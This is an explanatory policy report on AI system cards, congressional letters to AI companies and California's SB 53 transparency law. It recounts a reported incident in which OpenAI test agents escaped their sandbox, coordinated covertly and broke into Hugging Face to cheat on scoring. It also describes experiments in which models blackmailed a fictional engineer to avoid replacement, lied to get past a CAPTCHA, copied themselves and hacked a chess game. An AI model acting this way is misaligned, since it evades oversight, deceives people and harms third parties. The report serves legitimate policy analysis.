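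*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a broader assessment published that same month, was the third edition of an annual scoring of developers. It put the average score at 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Companies tended to disclose their evaluations of capabilities and risks, but did worse on explaining their methods, involving third parties, making results reproducible and reporting whether test questions overlapped with training data. Changes in which companies or practices an edition covers can explain part of a drop like this, so it doesn't prove that every developer became more secretive.

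The researchers and the senators agreed that disclosure was inadequate, but the problems they identified need different remedies. A company could publish a standard-format card on release day without giving readers a way to reproduce its tests. The researchers suggested that big companies try to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. A letter asking for voluntary improvement does little to change this.

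### What came of the December letters

The senators gave the companies a little over three weeks, including the holidays, to answer by January 8, 2026. None of the companies seems to have published a reply, though some may have answered privately. Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025) reports that Character.AI said it had given information to senators on the Judiciary Committee in response to an earlier request. A private answer may help a senator draft a bill, but outside readers can't compare it with the company's system cards.

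Eight months after the request for long-term research, there was still a clear gap in such research. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises members of Congress, wrote in August that much of what is known about people's interactions with chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures.

Two of the senators also backed bills on chatbots and minors. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Schatz worked on one with Ted Cruz and that OpenAI approved of it. Britt joined Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, in introducing the GUARD Act before she signed the December letter. The parents in Axios' report preferred the GUARD Act to proposals with what they called the "bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support".

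A House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, comes closer to addressing the letters' complaint about disclosure. The bipartisan bill, which its sponsors unveiled on March 26, 2026, would require developers of the largest models to disclose information about how they train them. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), companies wanted the federal government to lead on transparency to avoid having to follow different rules in different states. The bill can't have originated with the senators' letters, because House members had introduced an earlier version in December 2023.

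Legal deadlines may have put more pressure on the companies than a question from four senators, and they are a more obvious reason to publish. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller safety frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached. The institute found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked independent audits. These frameworks are not system cards, and the timing alone doesn't establish why the companies acted.

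### The Hugging Face incident and the House letter

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their isolated environment and reach the internet. They broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible.

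The leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing on July 31. In their letter, they expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity as it happened (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House Democrats, including Ramirez, sent a much longer letter on August 10, with 23 questions, many in several parts (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The break-in prompted the letter, and the members relied on published documents mainly to establish what had happened. The five footnotes cite one statement by Hugging Face, two by OpenAI and two news articles. The members did not mention a system card.

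The lawmakers asked OpenAI for records that a system card would rarely contain. They wanted the company to release its logs of the incident and the instructions and scoring incentives it had given the agents. They also requested the agents' reasoning traces, or a detailed account of what those traces show, and asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its permitted boundaries.

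Question 22 of the letter seems to draw on an outside critique. The members of Congress wrote that in February 2026 OpenAI had released a model it rated as a high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) that its Preparedness Framework prescribed. OpenAI's reason was that the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. But the members noted that OpenAI had acknowledged that same month that it lacked robust evaluations for this ability. The Midas Project had made much the same allegation earlier that year.

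The members gave no source for the question. The resemblance is close enough that a connection is likely, especially because the point depends on a technical reading of OpenAI's framework, but the members could have learned of the point from press coverage or arrived at it on their own.

If agents can spend more than four days on the internet carrying out an attack, OpenAI can hardly argue that its current models lack long-range autonomy. The incident therefore supports the members' demand for stronger safeguards now. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its framework in February, because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, not the February model.

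### OpenAI's reply and Casar's objections

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline. By then, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. METR published their assessment on August 26. It took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

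The researchers found that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

In its reply, OpenAI referred Casar to this assessment, its own blog post and conference presentation, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" in a follow-up letter on September 2. He wrote that OpenAI had not released the logs and that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not the same as publishing them.

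Casar listed nine unanswered questions. In one, he asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. In another, he asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. He did not include Question 22, about the February release. He set a new deadline of September 15.

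Casar was right that OpenAI had avoided some simple questions. The company acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but declined to describe or count them. Casar's demand for the complete logs is harder to judge, because they might contain working attack methods or other companies' data, which would be reasons to keep parts of them private. But OpenAI could have given a count, or stated how it had classified the models, without publishing any such material.

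### Where the later letters got their evidence

METR's published assessment gave legislators much more outside evidence. On September 9, Hawley, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Subcommittee on Disaster Management, opened an investigation with a six-page letter to OpenAI. He cited METR's findings on the scale of the attack and the agents' coordination. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he asked 16 detailed questions and requested company records by October 1.

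Hawley cited the limits of METR's work as well as its findings. He complained that the researchers could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. CyberScoop reports that he accused OpenAI of leaving these details out of its own technical report in August.

Hawley went beyond METR's findings on one point, writing that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. MeriTalk notes that the researchers had not determined when OpenAI became aware of the behavior. Casar had written that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5 and that the evaluations continued both times. Those alerts are good evidence that OpenAI could have known, but people at the company may not have understood what the alerts meant.

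Hawley also told Altman that more experts were warning about existential risks from AI and referred to statements by Anthropic researchers that week, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent a letter on the same date that dealt more closely with the usual subject of a system card. Blumenthal (2026) noted that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it had disclosed that the model was "less monitorable", meaning that people and monitoring software would find it harder to tell what the model was doing. He added that researchers, including some who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had warned that changes related to the model's chain of thought could make such investigations harder in future.

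Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had deployed the model despite this, so soon after its agents had evaded its safeguards. He also asked what OpenAI had done to assess "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", which are roughly designs in which a model repeats part of its internal computation without writing out the reasoning.

OpenAI disclosed an unfavorable result for a new model, researchers discussed it on X, and Senator Blumenthal cited their posts six days after the launch. This is the best-documented example in these letters of outside readers supplying a legislator with questions about a new model. Blumenthal's footnote for OpenAI's disclosure cites a post on X rather than an OpenAI document. His office evidently followed researchers' posts, but that does not mean anyone there had read OpenAI's own report.

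He also cited reporting and outside research on the incident itself. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. He asked how the company had failed to notice the posts, and argued that the case supported his bill for mandatory independent audits, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

In an August 10 letter to OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted passages from company documents in which each company had promised to stop or delay development under certain conditions. OpenAI, for example, had written in 2025 that if capabilities reached a "critical" threshold, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders said that the moment had come and asked all three companies to pause.

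He based his argument on recent incidents, a report that AI had helped create new viruses, and a remark by the head of the CIA comparing AI models to nuclear weapons. He also quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge, although Anthropic had since weakened it in version 3.0 of its framework. His argument would have been stronger if he had applied each company's own definition of the threshold to a particular model.

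OpenAI responded to the September inquiries much as it had to Casar. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, quotes spokesperson Nate Evans as saying that the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. Sanders and Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator set safety rules.

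### What a letter can compel

A company has no legal duty to answer a letter from a member of Congress. It can reply late, as OpenAI did to Casar, or send links instead of the information requested. Executives can also decline invitations to testify. In September 2025 Hawley invited executives from Meta and other companies to a hearing on chatbots, but they declined, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Hearing on Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*.

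A subpoena, by contrast, is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Members can issue one only with the authority of a chamber or committee, and committee rules determine whether the chair can act alone. Willfully defying a valid subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. Enforcement can be slow and uncertain because the chamber normally votes to refer the case and the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order compliance.

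Hawley was closer to having this power than the other senators who wrote to OpenAI about the incident, because he chaired a subcommittee, belonged to the majority party and had opened a formal investigation. The 29 House Democrats were in the minority, so they could not issue a subpoena or schedule a committee hearing by themselves. This is presumably why their letter also called on Congress to hold oversight hearings.

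Whether an inquiry has a committee's authority can matter even when a company answers voluntarily. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement in an investigation or review conducted under the authority of a committee or subcommittee. That law would probably cover an answer to Hawley's investigation. It is less clear whether it would cover an answer to the four senators who wrote in December 2025, because they were not writing on behalf of a committee.

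Companies also have more reason to be cautious about some questions than others. In 2024, OpenAI could answer many of the senators' questions by describing its policies or making promises. In 2026, Casar asked for a count of unauthorized actions, and Blumenthal wrote that breaking into other companies "could be considered a federal crime". A lawyer might well advise against volunteering a full list. A subpoena could force OpenAI to hand over the logs, but Congress would have to pass a law to make developers publish future system cards on time or in a standard format.

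## Testimony, expert reports and committee papers

Before a California legislative committee votes on a bill, its staff give members a written analysis that explains the bill, reviews the evidence for it and quotes letters from both sides. In 2025, staff cited four system cards in their analyses of SB 53, two directly and two through quotations in a report that the governor had commissioned. They did not mention any missing or late cards, although reporters had complained about several that spring.

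The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had tried a tougher approach the year before. His SB 1047 would have required safety protocols and outside audits, and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, wrote that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and set up a group of experts to advise on policy. Wiener then built SB 53 around disclosure. He now needed to show that the models could be dangerous and that publishing information about them would help, and system cards offered some evidence for both.

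John Bennett, on the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, prepared the committee's 53-page *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) for the hearing of July 16, 2025. Wiener amended the bill heavily on the Assembly floor in early September, so the committee had to hear it again on September 11. For that hearing, Bennett prepared a second, 29-page paper, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

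### The CAPTCHA and blackmail tests

Both analyses have a passage on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. One paragraph describes four experiments in which models had shown what staff called "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight".

Two of the four came from system cards. Citing OpenAI's GPT-4 card, staff wrote that the model had tried to hire a person through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When asked whether it was a bot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision. Staff also described an experiment, citing page 27 of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers told the model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer managing the change was having an affair.

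The other two experiments came from outside researchers. Staff cited a paper by Meinke and colleagues for the experiment in which a model copied itself onto the computer meant for its replacement, and an article in TIME for the one in which models cheated at chess by hacking their opponent. Critics and independent researchers could therefore be cited in the committee's papers without going through a developer if they had run their own test, but the papers cited nobody for commenting on someone else's system card.

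The GPT-4 case is less clear-cut than it appears from the footnote. OpenAI's card credits the exercise to the Alignment Research Center, an outside group whose testing team later became METR. When a legislature cited OpenAI for the finding two years later, it was citing outside work that OpenAI had published.

A citation to a card also doesn't prove that staff found the story there. News outlets covered the blackmail test widely in May 2025, two months before the first hearing, so staff may have read the coverage and then looked up the original. The page number cited for Anthropic's card suggests that somebody opened the card, but the GPT-4 footnote doesn't include a page number.

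### Did Claude blackmail an engineer?

In July, staff wrote that "the model blackmailed the engineer as a means of self-preservation". In September they wrote that it "indicated an intent to blackmail the engineer". The rest of the paragraph is almost unchanged, and staff gave no reason for the edit.

In a role-play described in Anthropic's card, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic wrote that it had designed the scenario so that blackmail was the model's only way to improve its chances of avoiding replacement, and that when it had other options, the model preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

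The July sentence is misleading because the engineer was fictional. A legislator who read it quickly could have thought that Claude had threatened an Anthropic employee. The September sentence is more careful, but it arguably understates what happened, since Claude actually made the threat within the role-play and didn't just indicate an intent. "Attempted to blackmail a fictional engineer" would have been accurate without adding length.

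Legislators would not learn from either version that the company and the engineer were invented, or that the researchers had closed off the alternatives. The second omission matters more for policy, because a model that resorts to blackmail when it has other ways to object is considerably more worrying than one that does so when researchers have left it only blackmail or acceptance. The test still shows that the model would make the threat in some circumstances, which is a fair reason for concern, but it provides little evidence of how often those circumstances would arise in ordinary use.

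In both analyses, staff cautioned that the behaviors came from research settings, that experts disagree considerably about the risk from deceptive AI, and that the evidence is limited, though growing. They used the tests only as background, and nothing in the bill depended on whether Claude had carried out a threat or only planned one. The error therefore probably did no harm, but staff made it even though they were careful enough to cite the page.

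### What the governor's experts wrote about disclosure

Newsom's expert group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. The report did not endorse any bill, but SB 53's supporters treated it as the bill's foundation. When Wiener announced his main amendments on July 9, Encode AI (2025), a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said in a press release that the changes would "codify" the report's recommendations.

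In the passages that committee staff quoted, the experts began their case for disclosure by arguing that AI developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks, and that outsiders can't make good policy without it. The experts compared this with the history of the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. They also cited the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted harms that outside assessors might have helped to limit.

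The tobacco comparison is only partly convincing, because tobacco companies concealed their worst findings, while Anthropic published the blackmail test on its own website. But a reader of a voluntary card sees only the bad news the company chose to publish. The historical cases are a reason to want a rule about what cards must include, even if some companies have so far been fairly candid.

The experts also wanted developers to explain how they use test results to decide that a model is safe enough. They called this a "safety case", meaning a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. They warned that readers may take published evaluations as assurances of safety, "potentially undesirably". A long list of tests can reassure readers even when the tests are weak or the developer has left out the most important ones.

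For these reasons the experts did not think that disclosure by developers was enough. A company can only disclose what it knows, they wrote, and developers alone do not fully understand the technology. They saw three advantages in evaluations by third parties:

- there are far more potential outside evaluators than any company could hire;
- they come from a wider range of backgrounds, so they are likelier to notice what a company's own testers miss;
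- they do not depend on the developer for money or contracts.

People who commented on a draft of the report in March 2025 replied, in effect, that such evaluators barely existed yet, citing immature standards and the difficulty of getting access to models. Committee staff accepted both arguments in July and proposed annual audits starting only in 2030. Wiener had removed that requirement by September.

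The experts also predicted that disclosure and outside verification together would lead companies to compete on safety, because anyone could see when one of them fell short. Google's response to the criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro partly supports this prediction, though xAI drew much less criticism for publishing nothing.

One group of outside critics did have a clear route into the California report. A letter from the Secure AI Project (another of the bill's sponsors) and its allies says the report prominently cited the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers' disclosures and found falling marks in December 2025. Rishi Bommasani, the report's first-named author, had also helped to create the index. The letter adds that some of what SB 53 would require in a company's safety protocol mirrors components of the index. These critics had a much closer connection than usual because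 they were academics whom the governor had invited to help, so they did not have to persuade a legislator to read their work.

### Two quotations behind an amendment

System cards affected the bill most directly in July, through two quotations that committee staff took from page 12 of the California report.

In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google wrote that the model had "passed our early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. Google thought revised versions might reach the critical capability level in the next few months. At that level, a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. In the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected models to cross its high-risk threshold soon.

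Wiener's draft of SB 53 required developers to describe their testing procedures and the steps they took to reduce risks. Staff thought this might not be enough to show what a model could do. They noted that both companies had expressed their warnings in terms of thresholds. Readers learn little from the result of a biology test unless the company has said in advance what result would count as dangerous and what it would then do. With that information, they can check whether the company kept its word.

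Wiener agreed to amend the bill accordingly. Developers would have to publish their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risks, report whether each new model had reached them, and explain their reasoning. The July amendments would also have required developers to notify the attorney general the first time a model crossed one of their thresholds.

Influence is rarely documented better than this. A developer wrote a sentence in a system card, a group of experts quoted it, and legislative staff quoted the experts and gave the quotation as a reason for amending the bill. The main doubt is about the order of events, since staff and Wiener may have settled on thresholds before looking for examples. Staff called thresholds "ubiquitous" among AI developers, and companies had promised at Seoul to set them, so the idea was available from many other sources. Staff probably used the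 quotations more to explain the amendment than to arrive at it.

Staff were optimistic in also hoping that outside experts would verify developers' reports by testing models against the published thresholds. Google's threshold depends on how much a model would lower the cost of a serious cyberattack, which is hard to measure even with full access. An outsider using the public version of a model would also run into its safeguards, and might underestimate what it could do without them. Published thresholds make a company's claims easier to question, but outsiders usually need the company's cooperation to check those claims.

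The experts and staff made good use of cards that other readers had criticized. British parliamentarians would soon rebuke Google for publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro card late. The passage from the o3 card repeated a warning that OpenAI had first given in its Deep Research card, which was also late. Staff treated both statements as useful evidence of how companies judge risk and did not mention the delays.

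The threshold requirement survived in a reduced form, but neither quotation appears in the September analysis. Staff had placed them in a section on proposed amendments, and by September the requirement was part of the bill. A legislator who read only the September analysis would not have learned that Google's and OpenAI's cards had been part of the argument for it.

### Thin cards and late cards

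Staff made one general criticism of system cards, in the same words in both analyses. They wrote that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth" between developers, which can give the false impression that some models are safer than others. They cited no source and gave no examples.

A developer that tests for blackmail and reports what it finds will look worse than one that never ran the test. The committee's own paper cited OpenAI and Anthropic for alarming model behavior because both had disclosed it in their system cards. That passage does not mention Meta, whose thin report on Llama 4 had drawn complaints that April. Requiring every large developer to report on the same risks would reduce the disadvantage of disclosure but not remove it, since companies could still choose easier tests.

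The committee's papers address lateness only through a hypothetical case. The July amendments set out penalties in tiers, and staff gave "the late publication of a required report" as an example of the least serious kind, an unknowing violation that endangers nobody. The maximum fine for that kind would have been $10,000. A first offender would have had 30 days after a notice from the attorney general to fix the violation, which it could have done by publishing the missing document. A knowing violation could have cost up to $100,000 even if it endangered nobody.

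Under those rules, Google might have paid nothing for its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on whether the attorney general considered the violation knowing. The committee evidently regarded a late report as closer to a paperwork error than to a breach of trust, while PauseAI and the British parliamentarians took almost the opposite view.

The proposed findings at the start of the July bill were even more favorable to the companies. The Legislature would have declared that AI developers had already voluntarily promised to write safety protocols and publish the results of their risk assessments. This was true, but the findings left out whether the developers had kept their promises.

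### Why supporters left out the failures

The letter from the bill's supporters that staff reproduced in July did not fill this gap, and it did not name Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 or any other release that had come with a late system card or none. The Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that companies were managing serious risks without any legal requirement to tell the public how, but they also described the bill's demands as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

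They had a plausible political reason. Newsom had vetoed a bill that opponents portrayed as burdensome, and the easiest answer to that charge was that companies already did most of what SB 53 required. Listing the promises that several leading companies had broken would have made the law look more necessary, but it would also have made it hard to argue in the same letter that compliance took almost no effort.

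AI Lab Watch and the Midas Project, two of the most persistent outside readers of company safety documents, were on the committee's list of registered supporters at both hearings. The list gives only their names and positions, and nothing in the committee's papers connects their criticism to a particular provision.

Opponents had more specific requests about system cards. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked Wiener to drop the separate transparency report and let developers "rely on existing transparency practices such as model cards", with a high-level summary of evaluations and any third-party assessments. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected to publishing detailed reports at release, arguing that rivals could learn from them and malicious users could exploit the weaknesses they revealed.

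The security objection has some merit for details such as how a company protects its model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The California Chamber compared publishing these details to a bank posting a map of its security cameras. The objection is weaker for the findings that system cards usually contain. Google could say that a model had passed an alert threshold, and OpenAI could say that its models might soon help novices with biological weapons, without telling an attacker how to do anything. The California report made a similar distinction between general information about risks and specific details of vulnerabilities.

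By September the bill allowed a developer to meet the reporting requirement through a system card or model card, and called for summaries of risk assessments instead of results. In the September analysis, staff listed "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the ways Wiener had narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns. They did not attribute the clause on system cards to the trade groups by name, and Wiener had also negotiated with the governor's office. But the trade groups had asked for something close to it in writing two months earlier, and in September they thanked him for the change to summaries. The committee's papers show more influence on the role of system cards in SB 53 from the bill's opponents than from anyone who had criticized a card.

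### Testimony at the hearings

Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee approved the bill 9–0 in July. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the basis of the bill is that companies define their own safety protocols and publish them, "and then they will have to follow them".

At the September hearing, each side could call two witnesses, who had two minutes each (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode made the sponsors' argument about disclosure. He said many companies had already committed publicly to basic safety testing and transparency, and SB 53 would be the first law to "actually hold them accountable to those promises". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, the third sponsor, spoke about CalCompute, the bill's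 plan for a public computing cluster. The Secure AI Project's representative only registered support.

None of them mentioned a system card. Billen's point about promises is close to the one PauseAI had made against Google, but he did not say that any company had broken a promise. The closest he came was citing a letter in which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had told a large AI developer that the industry was not where it needed to be on safety. A witness with two minutes to speak may well prefer citing an official's conclusion to arguing about a document's date.

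Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, then asked Wiener for the worst scenario that the bill might prevent, which gave him an opening to use the cards. He mentioned weapons of mass destruction and attacks on the banking system or the electric grid, and said that "these are all things that have sort of come out from the labs". He did not cite the blackmail test or either company's threshold warning, though the analysis given to members included a version of the blackmail test. His answer fits the way staff had used the cards, as admissions by the companies. The industry can't easily dismiss such evidence as the work of activists, and legislators can rely on it without judging a critic's credibility.

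The most explicit defense of system cards in the September papers came from Anthropic. Writing in support of the bill, the company said that it released "comprehensive system cards" and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. It warned that without a law, competition could give companies more and more reason to "dial back" their safety work and disclosures as their models grew more powerful.

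Anthropic had an interest in giving this warning. It already did most of what the bill required, so the law would cost it little and might force its rivals to spend more. That doesn't make the warning wrong, and critics of Google and OpenAI had been saying for months that disclosure was already getting worse. But Anthropic wrote about the danger as a future possibility, and its description of its competitors didn't mention the late Gemini card or OpenAI's decision not to publish a card for GPT-4.1. Anthropic had little reason to accuse its rivals by name when it was asking the Legislature to regulate the whole industry.

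The committee passed the bill 12–1. The California Legislature (2025) also published a shorter analysis of SB 53, which refers readers to the September paper for the full account. Legislators who followed that reference would have found the corrected description of the blackmail test and the complaint that model cards vary widely, but no example of a missing card.

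## What California's SB 53 requires in a transparency report

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, 2025, the day after the committee's vote. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, and Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 29. Since January 2026, developers of the largest models have had to publish a transparency report by the day they release a new model. The law is much less strict about the report's contents than about this deadline, because lawmakers cut most of the July draft's detailed requirements before the final votes.

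### Which models and developers the law covers

The reporting duty is in section 22757.12(c) of California's Business and Professions Code. Whether it applies to a particular release depends on four definitions, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, sets out in full:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original training run.
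- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to train one.
- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.
- To deploy a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone the model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count.

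A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must appear clearly and conspicuously on the developer's website "before, or concurrently with" the deployment, so a company that needs another month to write up its tests must delay deployment to comply.

The law sets no test for when a modification is substantial, but each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides. The four US senators who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 complained that developers choose for themselves what counts as a major release. SB 53 largely leaves that choice with developers for updates, but outside readers can check whether a large developer follows its written criteria.

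### Seven basic items and four summaries

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish seven items:

1. the address of its website;
2. a way for a person to contact it;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages the model supports;
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

None of these concerns safety testing, and a company would probably put most of them on a product page anyway. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* explains that Wiener required a report from every frontier developer, including smaller ones, because Newsom had objected when he vetoed SB 1047 that it did not protect against risks from small companies.

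The basic report does little to address Newsom's concern. A start-up whose model could help people make biological weapons would comply by listing the model's languages and release date, without mentioning weapons. It would still have to report critical safety incidents to the state, but only after they happened.

Large frontier developers must add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk they conducted under their safety framework;
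- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- other steps they took to fulfill the framework for that model.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. A company can therefore comply without disclosing anything about what its chatbot tells a suicidal teenager, the problem that prompted the senators' letters.

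The law also sets no minimum for a summary. A developer has to summarize only the assessments it made under its own framework, so a company whose framework calls for few tests will have little to report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its September analysis that the bill prescribed no particular standards for these disclosures. But elsewhere in the analysis, staff wrote that the report "must include the results of any risk assessments", along with mitigation steps and evaluations of how well those steps worked. That describes the July draft better than the bill the committee was about to vote on. A legislator who relied on that description would have expected fuller reports than the law requires.

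A developer can publish its transparency report by including the required information in a system card or model card. This is sensible, since readers already know where to find system cards, and a separate document would mostly repeat them. But the developer doesn't have to mark which passages are there to satisfy the law. In a card of a hundred pages or more, a critic may have to search for the sentence on outside testers and, if they don't find it, may not be certain that it is missing.

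The last paragraph of the subdivision encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practices in their disclosures.

### Redactions

A developer may redact its report where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

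Industry critics objected to having to explain redactions. The Chamber of Progress argued in July 2025 that even describing the redacted material could expose business strategies or vulnerabilities, and the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies were still making a similar objection in September. Wiener kept the rule with almost the same wording.

The rule nevertheless became weaker because of a change elsewhere in the bill. The July version would have required developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, so a company that wanted to hide a result would have had to redact it and say why. The enacted law requires only a summary, so a company can leave out an unfavorable test without redacting or explaining anything. Leaving out the one alarming result might make the summary misleading, but a company can omit a good deal before it reaches that limit.

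### What the July drafts would have required

In May 2025 the Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none. Wiener added the transparency requirements on July 8 and announced them the next day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A week later, he accepted amendments drafted by committee staff that made the requirements for the report more demanding. By September 5, he had removed most of what both July versions required.

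| Subject | July 8 draft | With the July 16 committee amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Results, steps taken, and tests of whether those steps worked | The same, plus why the evidence supports the results | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Outside testers | Time and extent of access before release, independence, and constraints | The same | A summary of the extent of their involvement |
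| Decision to release | Reasoning, process and limits of the tests, if release would pose a catastrophic risk | The same, for every model covered | Nothing |
| Capability thresholds | Nothing | Whether the model had reached one, and what the developer did | Nothing specific, though the results may show it |
| Risks from internal use | Published on the developer's website | The same | Confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services |

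The cut to the clause on testers probably matters most to outside readers. When a card says an outside group tested a model, that group may have had six weeks with full access or an afternoon with the public version. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in July, the draft would have required a developer to disclose whether the testers were independent and whether it had limited what they could examine or what they could tell the public or government officials. Without those facts, a reader can't tell whether "no serious problems found" is reassuring.

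The first version of the clause on reasoning required a company to explain its decision to release a model only if the release would pose a catastrophic risk. No company was likely to admit that it was releasing such a model. The committee fixed this by removing the condition, so the clause would have applied to every covered model. It would also have applied to disputes like the one over Claude Mythos 5.2, where Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more confident than its evidence allowed. The enacted law requires companies to report results, but not the argument connecting them to the decision to release.

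There is a reasonable case for the change to internal-use assessments, because publishing a company's candid account of how its own model might evade its monitoring could help an attacker or lead the company to write less candidly. The drawback is that outsiders can't read the assessments. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was unreleased, so OpenAI would not have owed the public a transparency report on it. Any summary OpenAI sent to the state is exempt from California's public records law.

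Wiener also narrowed the set of models that require a report. The July version of the bill would have required a company that had trained at least one model above 10^26 operations to report on each new general-purpose model covered by its safety protocol. The company could have left a model out of the protocol only if the protocol explained how the company decides that some models pose no material catastrophic risk. Now a company must report on a new model only if that model itself exceeds the 10^26 threshold.

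### Who wanted the cuts

Committee staff attributed the cuts as a group to the opposition, and the trade groups' letters show what some of the concerns were.

In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the bill's disclosures "far too specific" and asked for high-level summaries. They worried that a developer that described its mitigations in detail would have to keep using them after a better method came along. They also objected to describing how far outsiders could reproduce a company's evaluations. The enacted law does not require developers to disclose anything about reproducibility.

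The argument that too much detail could leave a company stuck with old mitigations is weaker for a transparency report than for a framework, which describes what the company will do. A transparency report describes what the company has already done with one model, so the next report can describe something different.

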